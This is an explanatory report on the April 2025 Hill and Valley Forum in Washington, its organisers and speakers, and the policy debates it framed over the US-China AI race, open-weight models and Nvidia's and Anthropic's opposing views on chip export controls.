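# The 2025 Hill and Valley Forum and the Trump administration's AI agenda

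## The Forum, its organisers and the speakers of April 30, 2025

The Hill and Valley Forum, named for Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley, is a yearly meeting in Washington where technology executives and investors talk with members of Congress and government officials. Its organisers describe it as a bipartisan effort to use American technology for national security, which in practice has mostly meant competition with China. The 2025 forum took place in the US Capitol on April 30, one hundred days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, while the White House was still writing its AI strategy. Most of the day's discussion of AI was about a race with China and limits on the export of advanced chips, and speakers preferred the words "security" and "dominance" to "safety".

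### From a closed dinner to the Capitol

Many accounts trace the Forum to a private dinner on March 22, 2023. According to Bloomberg's *China Hawks Dine on Seared Branzino And Lament Threat to US* (2023), House Speaker Kevin McCarthy mingled with technology executives there, and the investors Peter Thiel and Vinod Khosla gave speeches. Thiel complained about TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, and about Apple's dependence on China. Khosla turned to AI, which he called "the really scary technology". The dinner took place the evening before TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress, which the organisers said was a coincidence.

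The organisers also called the 2025 edition the "fourth annual", although counting from 2023 makes it the third. They were probably including an earlier dinner. *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a Washington Post report from May 2024 reprinted in the Daily Herald, puts the first dinner in 2022, on Embassy Row, with about 100 guests. That fits what Jacob Helberg, one of the founders, told TBPN (2025), a live technology talk show that broadcast from the Capitol during the Forum. He said he had planned four tables of ten, and a hundred people came. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill Build an Anti-China Alliance* (2023), quoting that month's Wall Street Journal, reports that about 200 guests were expected at the 2023 dinner and that the group was "calling itself the Hill & Valley Forum". The dinners therefore seem to have begun in 2022, and the name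 reached the press a year later. *Speaker Johnson*, a press release from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, is consistent with a 2022 start because it calls the 2026 edition the fifth, though the Speaker's staff may have taken the number from the organisers.

The Forum's purpose changed as its guest list grew. The first dinner introduced legislators to start-ups that wanted to sell defence technology to the government. The group's focus then moved to the campaign against TikTok and, by the first public edition in May 2024, to AI.

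### The three organisers

Helberg is the best connected of the founders. He worked on policy at Google and in 2021 published *The Wires of War*, a book about technological conflict between democracies and authoritarian states. From August 2023 he advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. He sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, and lobbied hard for the 2024 law that ordered TikTok's sale or ban. Black (2025), in *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex*, notes that he had been a Democratic donor not long before. By April 2025 he was Trump's nominee for under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment. His husband is the investor Keith Rabois, formerly a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, officiated at their wedding.

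Delian Asparouhov is a partner at Founders Fund and a co-founder of Varda Space Industries. Peter Thiel, who co-founded Founders Fund, also co-founded Palantir and has ties to Vice President JD Vance, according to PYMNTS's *CEOs' Meeting With DC Lawmakers Shows Growing Big Tech Influence*. Christian Garrett is a partner at 137 Ventures, whose holdings include the weapons maker Anduril, SpaceX, the manufacturer Hadrian and the expense-software company Ramp, according to Axios's *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025). Founders Fund and 137 Ventures both helped pay for the 2023 dinner.

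Executives of several of these companies spoke in 2025, with two from Palantir and others from Anduril, SpaceX and Ramp. The clearest example was the Ramp session, where Rabois and Ramp's chief executive, Eric Glyman, appeared with Senator Joni Ernst, chair of the caucus that supported Elon Musk's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). They discussed how software like Ramp's could save the government money.

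Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had complained a year earlier, in the report that the Daily Herald reprinted, that the group wanted the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products and stay out of their way". Helberg replied that companies had also profited from making weapons in the Second World War, and that the country had profited more. He thus conceded that the companies have a financial interest, but whether the country also gains depends on the policy.

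### The day at the Capitol

The Forum filled a 450-seat theatre in the Capitol Visitor Center and ran for nearly twelve hours. Black counted more than 40 panellists. Confino (2025), in *Inside Washington's tech summit, Silicon Valley's elite gently make the case*, gives the theme as "Rebuilding America", while the organisers' website, Hill & Valley Forum, gives it as "Rebuilding Industrial Power in the AI Era". Helberg predicted at a briefing the day before that historians would see the 2020s as the decade when "reindustrialization" replaced globalization (The Washington Times, 2025).

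The sessions covered rare earths, humanoid robots, unmanned ships, rockets and federal credit cards. AI was the main subject of perhaps five of them and came up in many of the others. The investor David Friedberg, who was about to go on stage, told TBPN that it was "the same topic for everyone", which he summarised as "America leadership", "America strength" and "China bad".

Protesters interrupted Karp's session about five minutes in. Responsible Statecraft's *Tech bros go to Washington* has the fullest account. A woman on the balcony shouted that Palantir's AI technology "kills Palestinians". "Mostly terrorists, that's true," Karp answered. She asked whether "mostly" made it acceptable to kill innocent civilians as well, and security then took her out. A second protester also interrupted. Palantir had agreed the year before to supply Israel with technology for "war-related missions", but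 the exchange did not establish what the software did. Helberg told TBPN that the protesters had got in with fake press badges and called them "the pro Hamas crowd", a label that nothing in the reported exchange supports.

### Who spoke, and in what capacity

It matters who held office that day because a nominee cannot commit a department the way a cabinet secretary can, and some press reports got the titles wrong. PYMNTS described Helberg as already in office at the State Department, and *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* (Renbarger, 2025) called Emil Michael an undersecretary of defense. Both men were still awaiting Senate confirmation.

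The session list in Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett's *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast* also shows who shared the stage with whom.

| Speaker | Status on April 30, 2025 | On stage with |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials in office** | | |
| Doug Burgum | Secretary of the Interior | Alone |
| Mike Waltz | National security adviser | Brian Schimpf (Anduril) |
| Stephen Miran | Chairman, Council of Economic Advisers | Peggy Johnson (Agility Robotics), John Moolenaar |
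| Howard Lutnick | Secretary of Commerce | At the dinner, outside the recorded programme |
| **Nominees** | | |
| Emil Michael | Nominee for under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Kevin Weil (OpenAI), Ruth Porat (Google) |
| Jacob Helberg | Nominee for under secretary of state | Co-host |
| **Republican lawmakers** | | |
| Mike Johnson | Speaker of the House, Louisiana | Alone |
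| Bill Hagerty | Senator, Tennessee | Alone |
| Joni Ernst | Senator, Iowa | Eric Glyman (Ramp), Keith Rabois |
| Todd Young | Senator, Indiana | David Friedberg, Shaun Maguire (investors) |
| Mike Rounds | Senator, South Dakota | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Ravi Mhatre (Lightspeed) |
| Mike Lee | Senator, Utah | Shyam Sankar (Palantir) |
| John Moolenaar | Representative, Michigan | Stephen Miran, Peggy Johnson |
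| **Democratic lawmakers** | | |
| Jack Reed | Senator, Rhode Island | Qasar Younis (Applied Intuition), Josh Wolfe (Lux Capital) |
| Jeanne Shaheen | Senator, New Hampshire | Fatih Ozmen (Sierra Nevada Corporation) |
| Ritchie Torres | Representative, New York | Executives of MP Materials and Lilac Solutions, Clay Dumas (Lowercarbon) |
| George Whitesides | Representative, California | Tim Hughes (SpaceX), a former Space Force executive |
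| Gabe Amo | Representative, Rhode Island | Rob Lehman (Saronic), two investors |

That makes twelve lawmakers, against the ten in Black's report. Responsible Statecraft adds a thirteenth, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana.

Other executives and investors had sessions without a lawmaker or official: Karp, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Safra Catz of Oracle, Khosla, and Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital had invested in OpenAI. Hsiao Bi-khim, Taiwan's vice president, spoke by video. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three companies that build the most advanced AI models, each sent a senior figure. The published programme lists no speaker from a civil-society group or university who might have argued with them.

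Semafor's *US lawmakers, tech execs gather to discuss national security priorities* (2025) quotes Waltz, then national security adviser, promising that the administration would cut regulation and overhaul Pentagon contracting so that start-ups could compete. The next day, May 1, Trump announced that he would nominate Waltz as ambassador to the United Nations, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became interim national security adviser.

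Waltz's departure also ended his shared responsibility for the administration's AI action plan, a day after he spoke. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The new order directed officials to identify measures under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also gave the White House science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to write the action plan. The White House published the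 plan on July 23. Axios reported that the Forum co-hosted an AI summit that day, at which Trump was the main attraction.

In May 2024 the Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that Helberg and his associates were drafting an executive order for a future Trump presidency to dismantle Biden's AI rules. Helberg declined to comment. The report came eight months before the revocation, so it cannot show whether the White House used any of their text.

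### How bipartisan was it?

Helberg told TBPN that the Forum was "always designed to be a bipartisan, bi coastal alliance". Five of the twelve lawmakers in the recordings were Democrats, which supports the claim of bipartisanship. Shaheen, one of the Democrats, criticised the administration's first hundred days and discussed how cuts to foreign aid had created openings for Chinese influence. According to Confino, Reed, another Democrat, said that "threatening people with immigration" would make the country lose talent. He also objected to the cuts in university research funding.

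The staging was more lopsided. Burgum, Hagerty and Johnson, all Republicans, each had the stage to themselves, while every Democrat shared a session. Johnson used the closing address to set out three Republican priorities. Some tilt is natural because the party in power supplies the officials, but Helberg's opening remarks went well beyond that. "We have the best leader in the world," he said, and he called Trump "objectively and truly a sample of one", according to Responsible Statecraft. Helberg was then a Trump nominee, and the audience included senators who would vote on his confirmation. The tilt towards Trump predated the nomination. The 2024 forum ended with a video message from him, even though a Democrat was in the White House and the Democratic Senate leader was among the guests.

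The organisers wanted agreement on China, although the Hill & Valley Forum's *Why We're Here* refers to "a neutral, credible forum". When the venture firm Benchmark reportedly led an investment in the Chinese start-up behind the AI agent Manus, Asparouhov told reporters that Bill Gurley, a Benchmark partner, would not be attending but would be welcome if he "chooses to reverse his stance". Gurley did not reply to The Washington Times. A Democrat could criticise Trump's immigration policy from the stage, but no speaker argued for investing in Chinese AI.

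### What survives of the day

The main record of the forum is a podcast feed dated May 3, 2025, in which Helberg and his fellow organisers published at least 22 recordings, each with a summary and timestamps. The recordings are good evidence of what people said on stage, but the summaries are weaker because the organisers' staff wrote them afterwards and smoothed over what was said. One calls Waltz the nominee for United Nations ambassador, though nobody had publicly offered him that job when he spoke. The summary of Karp's session mentions a protester and Karp's thoughts on free speech but leaves out Palestinians. Accounts by reporters in the room fill some of these gaps. TBPN's live interviews also help, although their automatic transcript gives the event's name as "Hillen Valley".

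Much of the day's business took place in private conversations. The feed has no recording of the dinner where Lutnick appeared, and the private meetings left no public minutes. Zach White, an investor who spoke to TBPN, advised founders to find out beforehand who controlled government money and then approach them, since they were "all walking around here right now". During the coffee breaks, attendees told Responsible Statecraft that lobbyists had done much to bring officials and start-ups together. Helberg said that every edition of the forum had led to legislation as "a direct result of people having conversations here". He named no bill in that interview, and outsiders cannot trace one to a private conversation at the forum.

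## The race with China: what speakers meant and what they asked for

Almost everyone on stage agreed that the United States was in a race with China over AI, but they sometimes meant different things by it. Some meant a contest to build the strongest models, and others meant a contest over whose AI the rest of the world would use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon nominee, had weapons and deterrence in mind. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, talked mostly about power stations and mines.

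A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Burgum told the Daily Wire that the US had a technological advantage but that "China is winning on electricity", according to The Washington Times (2025). Joshua Kushner, the OpenAI investor, used two meanings in one session. He said the US was "in first place", which was true of the models, and then warned that a Chinese victory would give Beijing the ultimate soft-power tool to spread its values, as Black reports. That kind of influence depends on how many people use Chinese models, and China could gain it without building the best one.

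### The shared argument

No speaker set out the whole case in order, but most of the remarks about AI fit into one argument:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which country is more powerful.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. AI systems that lack democratic values would do lasting harm if they led the world.
4. The US is short of electricity, minerals and talent, and slow procurement and heavy regulation hold it back further.
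5. The government should therefore remove those limits.

Kushner came closest to making the whole case. Helberg and colleagues quote him calling American leadership in AI "the most important moment in our lifetimes". He wanted policies to secure talent, energy and compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips), and he urged Washington to treat the moment as "an absolute crisis". Alex Karp of Palantir also said that the US had to win the AI arms race but, judging by the organisers' timestamps, he did little to argue for that claim and spent most of his session on Israel, his book and how to build a company.

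Someone can accept the first three claims without accepting the list of obstacles. Democratic senators Jack Reed and Jeanne Shaheen also wanted to compete with China, but they thought the administration was creating some of the obstacles itself.

### Does a lead in AI decide national power?

Of the speakers, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, most clearly resisted the idea of a race with a finish line. When the moderator asked what the government should do to win, he answered that AI was "an infinite game" and not "a 60-minute clock", according to an unofficial and partly paraphrased transcript, Millionaire Retail Investors' *Jensen Huang on AI Factories, Physical AI, and the Future of Work*. He then described the game in layers, saying that the technology depends on researchers and that "AI factories", his name for data centres that turn electricity into AI output, depend on energy. The last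 layer is the use of AI across the economy. He said the winners of the last industrial revolution were the countries that applied its inventions, whoever had invented them.

Huang said that every company that makes things that move, from cars to lawnmowers, will eventually run a second factory to produce the AI for them (Confino, 2025, *Jensen Huang says all companies will have a secondary ‘AI factory’*). He sells the chips for such factories, so he has a financial interest in this view.

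The historical claim does have independent support from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who defends it at length in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world's chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, yet the US became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to how widely American firms adopted machine tools and trained engineers to use them. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the US, which used computers in more industries. If AI follows this pattern, Kushner was worrying about the wrong thing, because a few months' lead in the best model matters much less than how quickly ordinary firms adopt AI.

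The best reply is that AI may not follow the pattern, because some capabilities matter most in the months when only one side has them. Cyberattack is the clearest case. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. A government with sole access to such a model for five months could repair its own systems or break into those of others. The claim that AI leadership decides national power is therefore fairly strong for security, but Huang and Ding have the stronger argument on the economy.

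### How far behind is China?

The speakers had in mind DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 it alarmed American technology investors by releasing R1, a model that could reason through problems at a much lower cost than its American rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that at the start of 2025 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, were six to ten months behind the frontier. It later cut the estimate to four to seven months, according to The Decoder.

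Other estimates of the lag in months are similar. The research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited that figure to a House committee. CAISI (2026), the federal body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

Estimates of the gap in percentages sound more dramatic. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) puts it at a few percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, at around 3%. These figures compare test scores, which bunch together as models approach the maximum,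 so a gap of 3% can still represent months of work.

Comparisons also depend on the choice of tests. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks it had picked itself. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, tested it on hacking tasks and found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

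By November, two House committee chairmen were warning that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main example, in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), is a model from Zhipu. In September, an American developer found that it could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier, so there was still a lag. The larger change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, whereas Anthropic could choose who used Mythos.

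The speakers were therefore right that China was close, and it has since come closer, though the US still leads in the strongest models. Part of China's progress may depend on that lead. The chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and replicate their abilities, a method called distillation. A company that learns this way can follow closely, but it will find it harder to overtake the models it copies. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, faster American progress would also speed up China's.

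### The argument from values

Renbarger reports that Kushner said the most capable AI "needs to be built with American democratic values", and that otherwise the consequences would be "quite extraordinary for the Western world". He feared that people who got their answers from a Chinese model might absorb what the Chinese government wanted them to believe.

This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it. An American company can retrain a downloaded Chinese model and run it on its own servers, so it has a good deal of control over what the model does. The House chairmen reply that a modified copy still carries the original's training and behaviour, and that its origin is often undisclosed. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much political slant survives retraining, and how often any slant would show in a model that sorts customer complaints. The worry is stronger for chatbots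 that people ask about history or politics.

### Energy, minerals and regulation

Burgum told the Forum that "we can win the AI arms race with China" and still have enough power for cities. He wanted the government to stockpile critical minerals and to consider investing in some companies alongside private financiers. His most unusual idea was "sovereign risk insurance". Investors normally buy it against foreign governments, but Burgum wanted it "against our own". If a future president cancelled a fossil-fuel or mining project by executive order, the government would have to repay the investors' lost capital.

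Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and Ruth Porat of Google also spoke about energy production and the state of the grid. But Burgum's insurance would protect a coal or oil project whether or not it powered a data centre. The insurance would make Trump's energy policy expensive for a Democratic successor to reverse, and few people in the room would dispute the race with China as a reason for it.

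Speakers were more specific about minerals. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, warned that the United States was complacent about depending on China for rare earths and lithium. The other panellists described how Chinese producers could push prices down until competitors failed. James Litinsky, who runs the rare-earths company MP Materials, said that tax credits alone would not be enough to counter this.

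Senator Mike Lee of Utah blamed regulation, which he said ran to 100,000 pages a year and cost $1.5 trillion. He championed the REINS Act, a bill that would require Congress to approve major regulations. Both figures cover federal rules in general, so they don't measure what regulation costs AI developers. Lee connected regulation to AI mainly through energy, saying that regulatory burdens had put the US at a disadvantage to China. Faster permits for power plants would address that without changing how other federal rules take effect.

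### Buying weapons faster

Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, said that Trump and his team were "all gas, no brakes" on changing how the Pentagon buys technology. Trump had signed several executive orders on this. *Silicon Valley has been trying to shake up defense contracting for years* (Confino, 2025) quotes Michael's complaint that the Pentagon reduced risk at the expense of speed. In an AI race, he said, "every minute you're losing is costly". He also wanted the Pentagon to buy more ready-made commercial products.

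Brian Schimpf of Anduril asked for large orders, and said that his firm had "just written off" new air-to-air missiles because the Pentagon was already committed to other suppliers. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, proposed assigning several Pentagon programme managers to the same project and giving the contract to whoever did best.

Sankar's idea deserves a trial because it would create competition inside a department that is often the only customer. But the complaints behind it are older than the AI race. Palantir successfully sued the Army in 2016 over its exclusion from a contract, and talk of China made an old commercial request sound more urgent.

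Black sees all this as "a militarized innovation economy", run by people who care more about deterrence and dominance than about diplomacy or free trade. Cleveland-Stout, writing for Responsible Statecraft, concluded that the technology companies had learned to lobby like the arms maker Lockheed. An announcement in June 2025 strengthened their case. According to Axios' *Tech's dance with Pentagon speeds up*, the Army said it would make Sankar and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief and another Forum speaker, lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit for technology executives. Planning for the unit had begun before Trump's second term, so the Forum is very unlikely to have caused it. The companies' interests are a reason to ask for evidence that each purchase would help, but they don't show that the Chinese threat is imaginary, and Black grants that the anxiety about it may be sincere.

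### Skilled immigration

Talent was the only obstacle on which the speakers' advice conflicted with the administration's policy. Confino found calls for skilled immigration in session after session. Kushner wanted "the best people in the world" working in the US. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the country would "win this game" if it could keep the brightest minds. The investor Josh Wolfe hoped for a "brain drain" from China, and Vinod Khosla wanted the government to woo people with doctorates in mathematics, physics or AI. Qasar Younis, whose company Applied Intuition works with the Pentagon, worried about Chinese spies but wanted rules that targeted that risk rather than everyone.

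At the time, the administration was stripping international students of their legal status, and the authorities had detained some of them. Only Reed connected this with the loss of talent he warned about. He added that funding cuts had already halted research projects. Shaheen criticised the foreign-aid cuts and complained that Congress left agencies unsure of their budgets. The executives gave only general advice. None of the speakers mentioned that winter's quarrel among Republicans over H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

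Huang supplied the most quoted number on talent when he said on stage, without giving a source, that half of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese". In October he told an interviewer that about half were "in China", according to Fortune (2025). The claims differ because a Chinese citizen at a laboratory in California counts towards only the first. If the first is right, many of these researchers may already work in the US or be willing to come, so visa policy matters a great deal. The second suggests that visa policy would have little effect on most of them. Huang used the second claim to argue that they should at least build on American technology, which is also his argument about chip exports.

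### Open-weight models: a race the US was losing

"I don't want the best open weights model to be a Chinese model," Weil told the Forum. Open weights models spread quickly because they are cheap to use and easy to adapt. The panel discussed DeepSeek's models as a form of Chinese soft power. Weil said OpenAI planned to release open models one generation behind its best systems. That would give developers an American option without giving away the company's main product.

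OpenAI kept the promise in August 2025 by releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, in the same week as the more advanced GPT-5 (Gordon, 2025, *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*). The company told reporters that it was giving users what they wanted, but Sam Altman was franker about the competition. He said that without the release, the world was heading towards being "mostly built on Chinese open source models", according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China’s AI surge*.

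It did not give Weil the result he wanted. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China commission on which Helberg once sat, reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. That was the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The paper describes a loop in which wide adoption leads users to improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. OpenAI's decision to stay a generation behind was probably part of the problem, since Chinese companies were giving away some of their best work.

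The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on American use of these models on November 20, 2026. Moolenaar had spoken at the 2025 Forum, on a panel about humanoid robots. The chairmen examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that the US had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers wanted. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers for an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

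The chairmen compare this to Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly fair, because neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. Companies would become dependent later, if they needed newer versions and the terms had changed. The chairmen point out that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

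They made twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In September, Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models. A month earlier, an open letter published by Microsoft (2026) had argued that American leadership would be measured by a strong open ecosystem, not by one frontier model. More electricity and fewer regulations, the main requests of April 2025, could lower the cost of building such models, but an American company would still have to decide to release a good one for free.

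## Export controls: withhold American chips or spread them

People who thought the United States had to beat China disagreed about whether to sell chips abroad. Jensen Huang wanted Nvidia's products in as many countries as possible. Anthropic, which had sent its co-founder Jack Clark to the Forum, wanted Washington to ration them. Both made their case on April 30, Huang to journalists and Anthropic on its website. A rule that would have put limits on chip sales to most of the world was due to take effect two weeks later.

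### How the controls work

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted country needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS rejects nearly every application. Under "case-by-case review", it may approve one, usually with conditions. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those manufactured for Nvidia in Taiwan.

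BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting any chip rated 4,800 or more to China requires a licence.

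Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its rating at about 2,400, well under the limit. But it gave the chip fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. In April 2025, three weeks before the Forum, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 as well.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration had barred China from buying the most advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the ban a year later. In its last week in office, it published the diffusion rule, which extended licensing to the rest of the world and gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply. The rule was an attempt to balance control of the technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

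| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan | No limit |
| Second | Most of the world, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington |
| Third | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

The caps were looser than they look. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count toward the caps, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company from the second group that met security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years outside its country's cap. The H20 did not count either, because the cap applied only to chips above the performance threshold, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*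 (2025).

Oracle, whose chief executive Safra Catz spoke at the Forum, rents out computing power around the world and strongly opposed the rule, calling it "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" in *America Last* (2025). The day before the Forum, the think tank CNAS (2025) suggested a compromise that would have let small orders through easily but kept something like the caps for countries that could overtake the US. It named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as two such countries.

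### Huang and Anthropic on the same day

Huang told journalists, "We need to accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world" (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). He did not know what the new administration's version of the diffusion rule would be, but said it had to recognise that the world had "changed fundamentally". He said China was "right behind us" and singled out Huawei, which designs its own AI chips. He had recently told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that controls were already pushing American chipmakers out of China and that the diffusion rule would force them to "similarly retreat from the rest of the world".

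Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten it. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it asked for a threshold below 1,700 chips, more money for enforcement, and larger allowances for second-group countries that signed agreements against smuggling. It also said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales", and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*.

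Nvidia had a point about the baby bump, because a footnote in Anthropic's full submission, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), shows that the woman was carrying Intel desktop processors. Another of its cases involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, compared with over $20,000 for an H100. But the submission also cites a case that is much harder to dismiss, in which Singapore prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips.

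Both companies stood to gain from the policies they recommended. Nvidia would sell more chips without the rule. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys Nvidia hardware, and it said in its submission that a shortage of chips was holding American labs back. Chips that Nvidia could not sell abroad would have been easier for Anthropic to get. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that national security is "bigger than the interest of any single company".

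### The case for withholding

Anthropic's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Compute is the main limit on how good a country's AI can be.
2. China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own.
3. The US can stop its chips from reaching China by other routes.
4. Withholding chips will therefore keep China behind.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "the embargo on high-end chips" was his company's main constraint, which is some of the best evidence for the importance of compute. Anthropic also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese labs threefold. The controls could explain the slowdown in China, although other causes may have contributed. Yet Chinese models stayed within months of the American ones. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee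 that Chinese labs compensate for their lack of compute by distilling American models. If so, chip controls cannot preserve the American lead unless American companies also protect their models.

Anthropic calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s before the new licence requirement. The shortage was smaller than those counts suggest, because a 910C can do about five times as much raw arithmetic as an H20. Huawei could have come close to replacing the H20 orders on that measure, but not what China would have bought if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips there. Limited Chinese production is therefore a strong argument for withholding top-end chips and a weaker one for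 withholding the H20.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the controls. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The controls still raised costs and caused delays, but if the estimate is right, China has obtained a good deal of the computing power they were meant to withhold.

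### The case for spreading

Huang's argument starts from the buyers:

1. If American companies do not sell them chips, rivals will.
2. The lost sales pay for Huawei's research instead of Nvidia's.
3. Countries that build their AI on American technology come to depend on it, which gives the US influence.
4. The US should therefore sell as widely as it can.

Huawei was not ready to replace Nvidia outside China. Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's 2025 output to stay in China, so a Swiss or Malaysian buyer who reached the cap would probably have had to wait or rent chips elsewhere. Huang was right that the controls gave Huawei customers inside China. They also gave Beijing another reason to subsidise the company, though China's campaign to become self-sufficient in chips began well before 2022.

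Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended three days before the Forum, mostly for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s. But its revenue that quarter was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier, and a company growing that fast could pay for its research without sales to China. The more serious part of this claim is that the controls help Huawei.

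People on both sides make the argument about dependence. The Biden administration defended the diffusion rule by saying it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and it used access to chips to get security commitments from other governments. Huang's approach would bring in more users but fewer commitments. He has the better case for friendly countries, since there was little reason to ration chips to Switzerland. Dependence works less well as a strategy for China, because Beijing can anticipate it and tell its companies to buy elsewhere, as it soon did.

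### What the administration did in 2025

On May 13, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That week, Trump announced AI deals in the Gulf with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the two countries that CNAS had wanted to keep capped.

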